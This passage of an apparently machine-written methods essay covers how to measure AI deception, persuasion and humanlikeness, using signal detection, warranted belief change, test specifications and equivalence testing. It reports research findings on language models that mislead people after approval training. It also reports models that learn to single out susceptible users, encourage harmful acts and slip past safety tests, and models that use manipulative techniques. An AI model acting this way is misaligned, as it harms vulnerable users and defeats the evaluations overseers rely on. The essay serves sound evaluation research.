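If the critique is right, the reading models misled people about answers the models could not have known. That is still deception by Park and colleagues' definition, because training the models for approval led people to false beliefs. MASK might not record any lies about the answers, since a guessing model may have no consistent belief to contradict.

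Looking inside a model may not help either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, like those Laubrock used, on the incorrect programs from the RLHF-trained model, and it did little better than chance. An earlier probe of this kind had detected bad code almost perfectly, with an ROC area of 0.993, but that code came from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. One possible reason for the difference is that the RLHF-trained model's internal activity didn't mark the programs as wrong, in which case only someone who checked the programs could have found the mistakes.

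## Persuasion: how far a belief should have moved

People often change their minds for good reasons. A chatbot that convinces a smoker that smoking causes cancer may rightly move the smoker's belief a long way. This makes persuasion harder to score than judgments about who wrote a text or whether a claim is true. A reader who thinks a student wrote an AI's essay has made a mistake, but a reader whose view of a policy moves by 10 percentage points may have been tricked or may have learned something.

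One approach is to look at the persuader's methods. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, counts any attempt to change a belief or behavior as persuasion. It reserves "manipulation" for attempts that deliberately get around a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. But methods don't determine the effect on the listener, since a manipulative message can fail and an honest one can move a belief too far. To judge that effect, we need to know how far the belief should have moved.

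### The warranted change

An ideal observer changes a belief only as far as the evidence supports. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new medicine works. A chatbot then describes a trial whose result is 1.5 times as likely if the medicine works as if it doesn't. The listener's initial odds were 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 1.5 gives odds of 0.64, or a probability of about 39 percent. If the listener ends up at 45 percent, the evidence warranted about 9 points of the 15-point increase, and the other 6 were excess.

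It is better to measure the excess in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because evidence simply adds to them:

log-odds afterwards = log-odds before + ln(likelihood ratio)

The warranted change is ln(1.5), or 0.41. The listener's belief changed by 0.65, which is 0.24 too much. On this scale the same evidence warrants the same change for everybody, whereas the warranted change in percentage points depends on the starting belief. Somebody who started at 90 percent should have moved only to 93. A listener who stayed at 30 percent would also have made a mistake, by moving 0.41 too little.

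The likelihood ratio depends on how the persuader chose the evidence. Suppose a trial has a 22.5 percent chance of a favorable result if the medicine works and a 15 percent chance if it doesn't, a ratio of 1.5. A chatbot that searches 20 such trials will find at least one favorable result 99 percent of the time if the medicine works and 96 percent of the time if it doesn't, so the ratio is only about 1.03. A listener who knows about the search, and learns only that it turned up a favorable trial, should raise their belief that the medicine works from 30 to about 31 percent.

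For values and policies, it is often unclear what the ratio would mean. An argument for school uniforms might include a checkable claim about bullying, but it might also appeal to equality or tradition. Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about uniforms because they care about different things. Their ratings of agreement from 0 to 100 aren't probabilities that something is true.

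Researchers can get around this by assigning people their values. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had persuaders reveal facts about three policy proposals to get a listener to choose one of them. In one experiment, each listener played a role with assigned preferences, such as liking AI safety and disliking fast development. The researchers also worked out what a simple rational program with the same preferences would have chosen given the same facts.

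When OpenAI's model o3 wasn't shown the listener's preferences or knowledge, it persuaded people in 51 percent of games, but the same conversations would have changed the program's choice in only 2 percent. This gap doesn't mean that people were persuaded far too often. Across all the games, with human and AI persuaders, people made the same choice as the program 61 percent of the time, an equally good one 20 percent of the time and a better one 19 percent of the time. When two proposals seemed equally good, the program kept its first choice, while people could go along with the persuader without making a worse choice.

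In another experiment, where people acted on their own values, the model o3 succeeded in 66 percent of games and the program in 12 percent. But here a persuader could also change what people cared about, and the program provides no way to judge whether those values should have changed.

### True answers and false answers

A more practical method is to have an AI argue for true answers and for false ones, then compare how far people move. If they move equally far towards both, they are following the persuader rather than the evidence. The two shifts give two measures:

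general compliance = ½ × (shift towards true answers + shift towards false answers)

discernment = ½ × (shift towards true answers − shift towards false answers)

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 1,242 online workers. Of these, 888 took a ten-question quiz on trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts, with two possible answers per question. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a human or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers were paid for right answers, and human persuaders for changing people's answers. The quiz takers knew only that their partner could be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

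People working alone were right 70.2 percent of the time. Claude raised their accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. Its general compliance was therefore 13.7 points and its discernment was −1.5 points. Human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction, so their discernment was 0.

Percentage points are slightly unfair to the quiz takers, who could gain only 30 points but lose 70. Signal detection theory avoids this problem. The table again treats wrong answers as the signal, so a positive c means a lean towards accepting the partner's answer. The last two rows come from a follow-up study that used DeepSeek v3 and some different questions.

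| Quiz takers | Right when partner argued for the truth | Right when partner argued for a falsehood | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | 70.2% | 1.06 | 0 |
| With a human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 1.09 | 0.23 |
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| Alone (follow-up) | 75.3% | 75.3% | 1.37 | 0 |
| With DeepSeek | 83.6% | 57.8% | 1.17 | 0.39 |

Claude made people more willing to accept an answer but no better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With DeepSeek, they became somewhat worse at this. The paper also reports how often people chose the answer their partner argued for. With two possible answers, these rates should match the accuracy figures, but for Claude's truthful arguments the rate is 88.6 percent and accuracy is 82.4 percent. Using these rates instead of accuracy raises d′ to about 1.3 with Claude and 1.4 with humans, so Claude's advantage still comes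 from people's greater willingness to accept its answers.

During the quiz, Claude's success at persuading people of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while its success with right answers didn't fall significantly. Human persuaders showed no decline with either. People seem to have noticed that Claude was sometimes wrong and started to resist its bad arguments, so a single conversation may make an AI look more persuasive than it would be over a month of use.

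People may learn much less about whether to trust an AI when they can't check its answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI. When people saw the right answer after each conversation, a consistently helpful AI persuaded them 67 percent of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21 percent. Without this feedback, the helpful AI persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent. Jones and colleagues don't treat this second difference as real.

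True claims had an advantage in these experiments only when people were already very confident of their answers. The questions were hard. In a preliminary test, students got 47 percent right, about what they would have scored by guessing. People who know little about a question have little to test an argument against, so a measure of discernment describes a particular audience answering particular questions.

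The stakes are high for political claims. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) argues that if true claims keep an advantage even when an AI may lie and invent evidence, AI persuasion could help restore a shared set of facts. If they don't, AI is a useful tool for people who want to mislead the public at scale.

### Whom the large experiments persuaded

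The largest experiments mostly use political opinions, which have no right answer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 issues. The participants were online workers who were fluent in English and had passed a writing test. Compared with a control group, a conversation moved their agreement by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. About two-fifths of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

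Among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position, the average effect was 15.2 points. People who already agree have less room to move, so the same model will seem less persuasive if more of the sample agrees at the start. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training has an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

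Some of this movement was probably warranted, because the models persuaded people mainly by making factual claims, but those claims were often wrong. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Telling another model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive, so the false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. We can't tell from the experiments how much of the 9.4 points was excess, because nobody knows how far a listener should have moved on each issue.

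In the British experiments, personal information added only 0.43 points to the AI's persuasive effect, although many people fear that an AI will use what it knows about them to persuade them. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, had suggested a larger effect. In it, 900 people debated questions from American politics and society with GPT-4 or another person, each defending a randomly assigned side. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, education, politics and a few other details, the odds of greater agreement with it were 81 percent higher than with a human opponent. Without these details, they were 22 percent higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

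The original paper concluded that personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) fixed a calculation error and found that the difference between GPT-4 with and without the details was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). "More persuasive" is also relative here, because in every other condition people tended to move towards the side they had been defending. Part of GPT-4's advantage was therefore that it didn't push people away from its position.

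Akbulut and colleagues tested a wider range of people and topics. They recruited 10,101 online workers in the UK, the US and India, and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro try to influence their views on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They gave two versions of the model the same kind of hidden goal, but told one to use manipulative techniques and the other not to deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI. After the task, the researchers also asked people to act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

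The AI had the most influence on investments and the least on health, where people who talked to the second version were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read the cards. Results also differed significantly in 22 of the 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US, so we may learn little about Indian users from a test on British workers.

In this research, experts have mostly been the persuaders rather than the listeners. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, compared AI's persuasiveness with that of elite debaters, including four world champions. A bank that wants to know whether a chatbot could talk its loan officers into a bad loan would need to test the chatbot on loan officers.

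### The few who are easy to manipulate

People differ in how easily an AI can persuade them. In the quiz with Claude, individuals followed its advice between 10 and 100 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. Each person answered only ten questions, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 points. After accounting for chance, the real differences between people have a standard deviation of about 14 points.

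An AI could learn to exploit these differences. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they felt tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most users gave better feedback when the chatbot gave sound advice, but a few "gameable" ones gave better feedback when it encouraged them to act on the temptation.

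Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were no worse than before training. The tests were unlikely to catch the behavior because they didn't include the kind of user who triggered it.

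A test on real people could miss it too. Suppose a chatbot moves 2 percent of its users 30 points further than the evidence warrants and has no such effect on the rest. The average excess is

0.02 × 30 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.6 points

A harmless-looking chatbot that moves everybody 0.6 points too far has the same average. If the first chatbot also corrected a 0.6-point error in everybody else's beliefs, its average would be almost zero.

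An effect of 0.6 points is also hard to detect. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment needs about 17,000 people in each of two groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the researchers could identify the susceptible users beforehand, they would need about eight in each group, and screening 800 people should find enough of them. A random sample of 100 users has a 13 percent chance of including no susceptible users.

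An experiment on susceptible people might harm them, so a developer can test the chatbot's behavior instead. The developer gives it pairs of conversations that differ only in the user's background and checks whether its advice changes. Williams and colleagues did this with two nearly identical users, one of whom seemed easier to lead. The developer has to guess well which traits matter, so it helps to draw the conversations from the model's training data.

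Another language model supplied the feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how many real users are gameable. Williams and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues as support, but the human evaluators there weren't asking for personal advice. The behavior is also hard to train away. Mixing in large amounts of ordinary safety data barely reduced it and sometimes improved the model's test scores, which made the model look safer than it was.

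### Listeners played by language models

Simulated listeners are cheap to run, and nobody gets hurt if an AI manipulates them. A developer could test a model on a million of them, including many that are easy to manipulate. But the results apply to real people only if the simulated listeners respond as people do.

Akbulut and colleagues collected real conversations and generated artificial ones, and found that Gemini used manipulative techniques more often in the artificial ones. They think this was probably because simulated participants converse differently from real people. The simulation therefore gave a misleading picture of the AI's own behavior, which is a separate problem from whether simulated listeners change their minds realistically.

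A simulated listener can also give the wrong answer about who is more persuasive. When Moore and colleagues hid the listener's preferences and knowledge from the persuaders, humans persuaded the rational program in 29 percent of games, while o3 did so in only 6 percent. With people as the listeners, o3 succeeded in 51 percent and humans in 34 percent, though this second difference could be due to chance. The program followed fixed rules about what to choose, so a language model might imitate people better, but one would have to test that.

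Some checks on simulated persuasion are too weak, because a simulation could pass them and still be badly wrong about how far people's beliefs move. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), for example, had language models persuade each other and found that most were more persuasive when the two models played similar characters. The paper treats this as a sign that the simulation works, because people also tend to listen to those who resemble them.

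A better check compares simulated and real listeners who start from the same beliefs. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) uses this design. People talked to a persuasive AI and reported their beliefs repeatedly during the conversation, and the researchers gave simulated listeners starting beliefs taken from the human data. Researchers can then compare how beliefs changed during the conversation as well as where they ended up.

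The simulation would have to reproduce how much belief change varies between people, as well as the average. If every simulated listener moved 0.6 points, the simulation could not help find the few people who move 30. It would also have to reproduce how differently people respond to true and false claims.

### What developers measure

Google DeepMind used Akbulut and colleagues' method for the manipulation results in its model card and safety framework report for Gemini 3 Pro. The reference observer for those results is therefore an adult online worker, and the baseline is a similar person who read one-sided cards. Akbulut and colleagues say that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also mention manipulation or related ideas in their public documents, and that the field is only beginning to develop standards for measuring it.

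The DeepMind study reports its results as odds ratios. If 20 percent of the people who read the cards change sides, and 30 percent of those who talk to the AI do, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and the ratio is about 1.7. A ratio of 1 means the AI is as persuasive as the cards. It doesn't show that people moved as far as they should have, because the cards may themselves persuade people of too much. Akbulut and colleagues call the measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes changes of mind that honest arguments produced. They don't say how high the ratio must be before a developer should hold a model back.

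The EU's AI Act sets a different kind of threshold, prohibiting manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers can't ethically cause such harm in an experiment, so Akbulut and colleagues measured small decisions about a petition or a few dollars and treated them as a warning of larger risks.

They also measured the share of the AI's messages that contained a manipulative technique, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, which can be done without a listener. In the conversations about public policy, this share was 30.3 percent when they told the model to manipulate people and 8.8 percent when they didn't, but the model changed people's views and behavior about equally often in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, so a developer that removed them would make its model more honest but not necessarily less influential.

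## Choosing the observer and writing it into a test

Two people can agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether an AI passes as human, because they may disagree about whose mistakes matter. Pensioners can lose money when they mistake a scam bot for a person, whether or not an examiner would make the same mistake. When a university checks essays, the examiner's mistakes cause the harm, because a false accusation can end an honest student's degree.

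People who favor different observers may also disagree about whether skill at spotting AI outputs lasts. Someone who favors experts has to assume that good examiners find new clues about as fast as developers remove old ones. Four of the five freelancers who read articles for Russell and colleagues coped when o1-Pro came out. Someone who favors ordinary users expects their skill to change and plans to measure it again. An ideal observer can't lose skill, but the detectors used in its place can become less accurate.

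The last disagreement is about whether a difference counts if nobody notices it. A consumer agency can ignore that a chatbot uses slightly more semicolons than people do, but a scientist can't ignore it when claiming that the chatbot writes exactly as people do.

### Matching the observer to the purpose

Most of this disagreement goes away once it is clear what the test is for.

| Purpose | Reference observer | Main measurement |
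|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a product needs an AI label | The product's ordinary users | Share who take it for a human without prompting |
| Checking essays, evidence or news | Whoever will do the checking | Hit rate at a capped false-alarm rate |
| Claiming that AI and human outputs are equivalent | The best available detectors | Whether d′ lies within a stated margin of zero |

An agency deciding on labels needs to know how many people mistake AI outputs for human ones, including people who never thought to question the source. It should report results for vulnerable groups separately, because an average can hide a few susceptible users.

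A lecturer or forensic examiner makes decisions about individuals. The test should give observers the time and tools that real examiners have. Researchers learn little about how a lecturer will do with 80 essays to mark before a deadline by testing a highly skilled examiner who has an hour per essay. The test also needs plenty of human writing by the kind of people whose work will be checked.

A claim of equivalence is about the outputs, so the strongest available detectors should judge them. Gifford (2026) points out in *Likelihood ratio for a binary Bayesian classifier under a noise-exclusion model* that even in medical imaging, researchers often know the ideal observer only approximately. Anyone who claims equivalence should therefore name the detectors that failed to tell the outputs apart.

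The same matching works for false claims. A test of a misleading prospectus could use savers to estimate the harm and auditors to find out whether a check would catch the false claims. A test of persuasion needs both an ideal observer, to work out how far the evidence should move a belief, and real listeners, to show how far their beliefs actually move.

### How two models can trade places

The choice of observer can reverse how two models rank. Suppose model A imitates stereotypes of how people write, with slang, typos and a moody tone, but does so in a very regular way. Model B doesn't imitate these stereotypes and writes more like real people. The figures below are invented, and the percentages assume bell curves with equal spread.

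| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users' d′ | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Users choose it as the human in a forced choice | 61% | 42% |
| Machine detector's d′ | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Detector chooses it as the human in a forced choice | 2% | 24% |
| AI texts the detector catches with 1% false alarms | 75% | 9% |

Neither model is equivalent to a human writer, but model A fools more people and model B is more humanlike. A consumer agency should worry more about A, while a university that relies on the detector should worry more about B, since 91 percent of B's essays would pass the detector.

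Something similar has happened with real systems. In Jones and Bergen's three-party test, people usually recognized Eliza as a machine but usually mistook the language models with personas for humans. GPTZero detected the personas well but did only slightly better than chance on Eliza. Poetry may be another case. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research in which readers identified AI-written poems with 46.6 percent accuracy and rated them above human poems for rhythm and beauty.

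A developer who publishes only one row of such a table can choose the row that suits the product. A developer who wants to seem safe would report the detector's results for A and the users' results for B.

### What a full specification fixes

Researchers often don't report the conditions under which people did a task. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that work with images. Forty-nine compared the models with people, but only one gave the time limit and only one gave the screen resolution.

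*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires any report that compares a model with people to state at least how much time the participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit, the report must also explain how the researchers motivated the participants and how long participants spent on a typical question. The standard asks for these details because people who are rushed or bored will seem less able than they are.

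A test of deception or humanlikeness should fix all of the following in advance:

- the population and how the researchers sample it
- the judges' experience with AI
- any warning that they may meet an AI
- the time they have
- the tools they can use
- whether they question the machine or read a transcript
- the length of the output
- the base rate
- the cost of each kind of mistake
- the answer format
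- any feedback
- how the researchers combine the judges' answers

The right population depends on the purpose of the test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That sample is reasonable for measuring general abilities, but it would leave out many of the people a chatbot is most likely to mislead.

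Incentives also need to match the kind of observer being tested. In a two-chat Turing test, *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) offered a bonus to both the judge and the human witness if the judge correctly identified the witness as human. Such a bonus helps show how well people can tell humans from AI when they try, but it would spoil a test of what they notice in ordinary use, such as when asking customer service about a phone bill.

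Whether judges can ask questions may matter a lot. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) had judges read finished conversations and say whether a human or an AI had taken part. The judges labeled 47 percent of the AI speakers and 34 percent of the human ones as AI, for a d′ of about 0.34. GPT-3.5 imitated people better than most of the models. But when other judges questioned GPT-3.5 and a person live, they correctly identified which was which every time.

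Rathi and colleagues found a much smaller gap between live judges and transcript readers. Their readers saw real interrogations, whereas the speakers in Zhang and colleagues' transcripts were chatting about topics such as films and sports, not trying to expose a machine. Anyone who uses transcripts should therefore report who asked the questions and why.

Longer outputs give judges more evidence, and length can also be a clue. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) matched human and AI texts on length so that detectors couldn't rely on it. Matching makes sense in a study of style, but if a product's answers are longer than a person's, it removes a clue its users would have.

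The number of items can also affect accuracy. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 judgments, before participants began to tire at around 30. The same people could therefore score differently on a test with five items than on one with 50.

The answer format affects which measures researchers can calculate. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, simulated experiments in which people were equally able in two conditions but leaned towards different answers in each. A sound measure would show a false difference in ability only 5 percent of the time. When the two bell curves had unequal spreads, d′ calculated from yes-or-no answers showed one much more often, and almost always in the largest experiments. With d<sub>a</sub>, which requires confidence ratings, the rate mostly stayed close to 5 percent.

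Confidence ratings are worth collecting whenever two groups may be biased toward different answers, such as people with and without a warning. But Levi and colleagues simulated at least 64 trials per condition, too many for judges who tire after 30. In a short test, a forced choice is a simpler way to keep this bias out of the result.

The rule for combining judges' answers can matter as much as the choice of judges. The 2023 test ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays by non-native English speakers. Schnell reports that all seven flagged 18 of the essays and at least one flagged 89. A school that acted on any single flag would have accused 98 percent of the writers, compared with 20 percent if it had required all seven detectors to agree.

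### A specification for a chat assistant

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its new chat assistant needs a notice saying it is an AI, or whether customers can already tell. Before collecting data, the bank could write down the following.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Population and sampling | Random sample of customers who used the bank's chat in the past year: 200 under 65 and 200 aged 65 or over |
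| Experience | No requirement, but customers report how often they use AI |
| Warning | None; the question about AI comes after the conversation |
| Time | No limit; the bank records the duration |
| Tools | The customer's own phone or computer, with nothing blocked |
| Interaction | Live, about a real question the customer has |
| Length | The whole conversation, with answers of normal length |
| Base rate | Another 200 customers talk to human staff and 100 to a crude scripted bot; nobody knows the proportions |
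| Costs | Taking the assistant for a person is the harmful mistake; the reverse costs little |
| Answer format | Six points from "surely a person" to "surely an AI"; the three points nearest "person" count as "person" |
| Feedback | None |
| Pooling | One answer per customer, with separate results for each age group |
| Pass rule | No notice needed if at most 12 of the 200 customers in each age group answer "person" |

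The pass rule is based on a limit of 10 percent of customers misled, which is at the low end of the shares that American courts have discussed in advertising cases. If the assistant misled 10 percent of an age group, a sample of 200 would contain 12 or fewer misled customers less than 5 percent of the time. If it misled only 5 percent of each group, it would pass in one group about 80 percent of the time and in both about 64 percent. A bank that wanted a better chance of passing a good assistant would need to test it on more customers.

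The bank can use the customers who talk to human staff to measure a false-alarm rate, then calculate d′ and c for each group, which would help it choose a remedy. If customers can tell the assistant from staff but are strongly biased towards answering "person", a reminder that the bank uses AI might be enough.

The scripted bot serves the same purpose as Eliza in Turing tests. If many customers call it a person, they probably misunderstood the question or weren't paying attention. Customers who pass this check may still miss subtler differences. An older language model, which people can usually but not always recognize as a machine, would be a more demanding control.

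The bank would need a second panel to find out whether the assistant keeps fooling the same few customers. Each customer might judge 12 assistant and 12 staff transcripts. Even then, a customer with a d′ of 1 would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0 to 2, so a list of individual scores would mostly reflect luck.

### Judges and texts both vary

Researchers can get more out of such a panel with a model that estimates everyone's results together. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, a study of how people judge logical arguments, explains the idea. Adapted to AI detection, the model in its simplest form is

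probability of answering "AI" = Φ(average + judge's effect + text's effect)

Here Φ, the inverse of z, turns a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. The judge's effect is positive for somebody who tends to say "AI", and the text's effect is positive for a text that seems artificial to most people. A fuller version adds a term for whether an AI wrote the text and lets that term vary between judges, which gives each judge a d′ as well as a c. The model pulls extreme results towards the average, most strongly for judges who gave few answers.

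Statisticians call judges and texts random effects when they treat them as samples from larger populations. Ignoring either kind of variation makes results look more certain than they are. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* reports that ignoring differences between groups of related observations can raise the false positive rate from 5 percent to between 20 and 50 percent. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* warns that if the analysis treats only the judges as a sample, the conclusions may hold only for the texts they read.

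In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), twenty-one people wrote opinion pieces with a chatbot's help, and about half had heard that a detector would scan their work. Then 251 judges made 1,999 comparisons between a warned writer's text and an unwarned writer's, and chose the warned writer's as the human one 54.13 percent of the time. A simple test gives a p-value of 0.0002.

That test treats the 1,999 comparisons as independent, but they all use texts by the same 21 writers. Suppose warnings have no effect, and the more natural-sounding text in a typical pair wins a little over 60 percent of the time. Chance differences between the warned and unwarned writers would then produce a gap this large about a third of the time. The experiment is good evidence that judges saw a difference between these two sets of texts, but weak evidence that warnings change how people write.

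Adding more writers would have helped more than adding more judges. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* observes that few researchers would trust a brain-imaging study that compared five people with five others, yet many make the same mistake with the items they show participants.

With enough answers per judge, researchers can report percentiles, such as the d′ of the least able tenth, as well as the mean. They should take these from the model, because raw scores exaggerate the differences between people. A percentile is also safer than the score of the single worst or best judge. Burnell and colleagues make a similar choice, preferring the 99th percentile to the maximum because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

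### What to borrow from radiology

*Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes multi-reader studies, in which radiologists compare two kinds of scan by having several readers interpret images from many patients. The readers should resemble the radiologists who would use the scan in practice, and they shouldn't know how common the disease is among the cases. Each reader sees the images in random order, often with at least a month between two readings of the same case so that they don't remember it.

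Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, calculate how many readers and cases a diagnostic study needs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the area under the ROC curve. They start from data on five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan.

| Readers | Conclusions apply to | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
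| 3 | Similar readers and cases | More than 2,000 |
| 5 | Similar readers and cases | 213 |
| 6 | Similar readers and cases | 170 |
| 8 | Similar readers and cases | 134 |
| 5 | These five readers, with similar cases | 126 |

Adding more cases to a study can't make up for having very few readers, because a small group reveals too little about how readers differ. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any conclusion about readers in general.

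Researchers can compare two AI models in the same way, with the models in place of the two scans and writing tasks in place of the patients. Having the same examiners judge both models is more efficient. In the MRI example, the study needs eight readers and a total of 2,144 readings if each reader interprets both kinds of scan, but 20 readers and 2,700 readings if each interprets only one kind.

The table's last row describes the five freelancers who read 300 articles. Five readers were enough by this standard, but the researchers picked them for their skill, so the results apply to those five or, at most, to people who could pass the same trial.

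Zhao and colleagues instead collected one judgment from each person. This design covers many judges and shows which pairs were hard, but it can't distinguish a poor judge from an unlucky one.

Radiology researchers often save effort by including a larger share of sick patients in a study than radiologists see in practice. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* used 500 cases, half of them malignant, and 17 readers at three levels of experience. Researchers can likewise raise the share of AI texts in a test, as long as they then recalculate the expected number of mistakes at the real base rate.

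### Showing that two outputs are equivalent

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that a test may find no significant difference only because the study was too small. Researchers nevertheless often conclude from such a result that people can't tell AI output from human output. No study can show that a difference is exactly zero, but it can rule out differences large enough to matter.

In an equivalence test, researchers first choose a margin, such as 5 percentage points either side of 50 percent accuracy. They then collect the data and calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for accuracy. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, they can claim equivalence at the 5 percent level. The interval is 90 percent because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, each with a 5 percent risk of error.

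The number of independent forced-choice judgments needed for an 80 percent chance of success is

(1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 860

The first number in brackets comes from the 5 percent level and the second from the 80 percent chance of success. The 0.25 is the variance of a single answer when the judge is guessing, and 0.05 is the margin.

A sample of 860 judgments is enough only if people are guessing. If their true accuracy is 52 percent, the study needs about 1,700. It also needs more if each judge gives several answers. With 20 answers per judge and a correlation of 0.05 between one judge's answers, the requirement rises from 860 to about 1,670 judgments, or 84 judges. Reusing the same texts raises the requirement further.

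Small studies will usually fail an equivalence test even when there is no real difference. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated language models that labeled data exactly as well as people. They passed its equivalence test only 7 percent of the time with 100 items and 52 percent with 300.

*BEAGLE* (2026) applied an equivalence test to d′. Seventy-one people judged whether records of students' work were real or came from an AI that simulates students. Their d′ was 0.15, and they tended to answer "real". The test treated a d′ within 0.3 of zero as equivalent to chance, and the system passed (p = 0.038).

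This is better evidence than a nonsignificant difference, but it is fragile. The 90 percent interval runs from just above 0 to just below 0.3, so people probably had some slight ability to tell the difference. The standard error matches that of 852 independent judgments, although each person gave about 12. If accounting for this repetition raised the standard error by 10 percent, the system would fail the test.

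The result depends heavily on the margin, so researchers should fix it before the experiment, as *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) requires. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis could use the smallest effect their study has enough power to detect. That would be a bad rule for an AI developer, who could get a wider margin by recruiting fewer judges. The margin should depend on the test's purpose, for example on how many extra people a difference of that size would affect.

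*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the tightest margin that the data support. One can do the same for *Can Humans Tell?*, which concluded from a p-value of 0.38 that people couldn't distinguish human from AI news. If only about 46 of the judgments were of human writing, the data can't rule out a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations between the ratings of the two, which is too large to support a claim of equivalence.

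A failed equivalence test doesn't prove a difference. *TextSeal* (2026) asked people to choose between answers with and without a watermark, using a margin of 5 points. The answers passed in four of five languages. They narrowly failed in Arabic because the interval reached 5.2 points, which mostly means that the study needed more Arabic readers. The test measured preference, so it can show only that readers didn't favor one version by much, and they may still have been able to see a difference.

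An equivalence test has an upper and a lower limit, unlike a Turing test, which has only a pass mark. With a margin of 0.35 either side of zero, model A would fail with ordinary users because they take it for the human too often. Model B could pass with users if the study were large enough, but it would still fail with the detector. Anyone claiming equivalence therefore has to specify the observer as well as the margin.

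### Capping false alarms

For essays and other cases where a mistake harms an individual, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) recommends starting with a cap on false alarms. An institution first decides what share of human texts it is willing to flag wrongly, say 0.5 percent. It runs the detector on texts it knows people wrote and raises the threshold until the detector flags no more than that share. Then it counts how many AI texts the detector misses.

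Someone who can put a number on how bad each mistake is could use the formula for the best cut-off instead. A cap is easier to explain to students, and it allows a fair comparison between detectors whose scores mean different things. For example, the threshold that best separated human from AI restaurant reviews was 0.002 for Pangram and 0.949 for GPTZero.

Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages by four AI models. Only Pangram caught nearly all of the AI passages while meeting a 0.5 percent cap on the share of human passages wrongly flagged as AI. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.71 percent of the human passages at thresholds of both 0.1 and 0.9, so it could meet that cap only with a threshold above 0.9.

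They also tried a cap of 0.01 percent, but their sample of 1,992 passages is too small to check it, since a single false alarm would be a rate of 0.05 percent. If a detector makes no false alarms on n human texts, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a cap of 0.5 percent therefore requires at least 600 human texts, and a cap of 0.01 percent requires about 30,000. These should be new texts, because the texts used to set a threshold will make it look better than it is.

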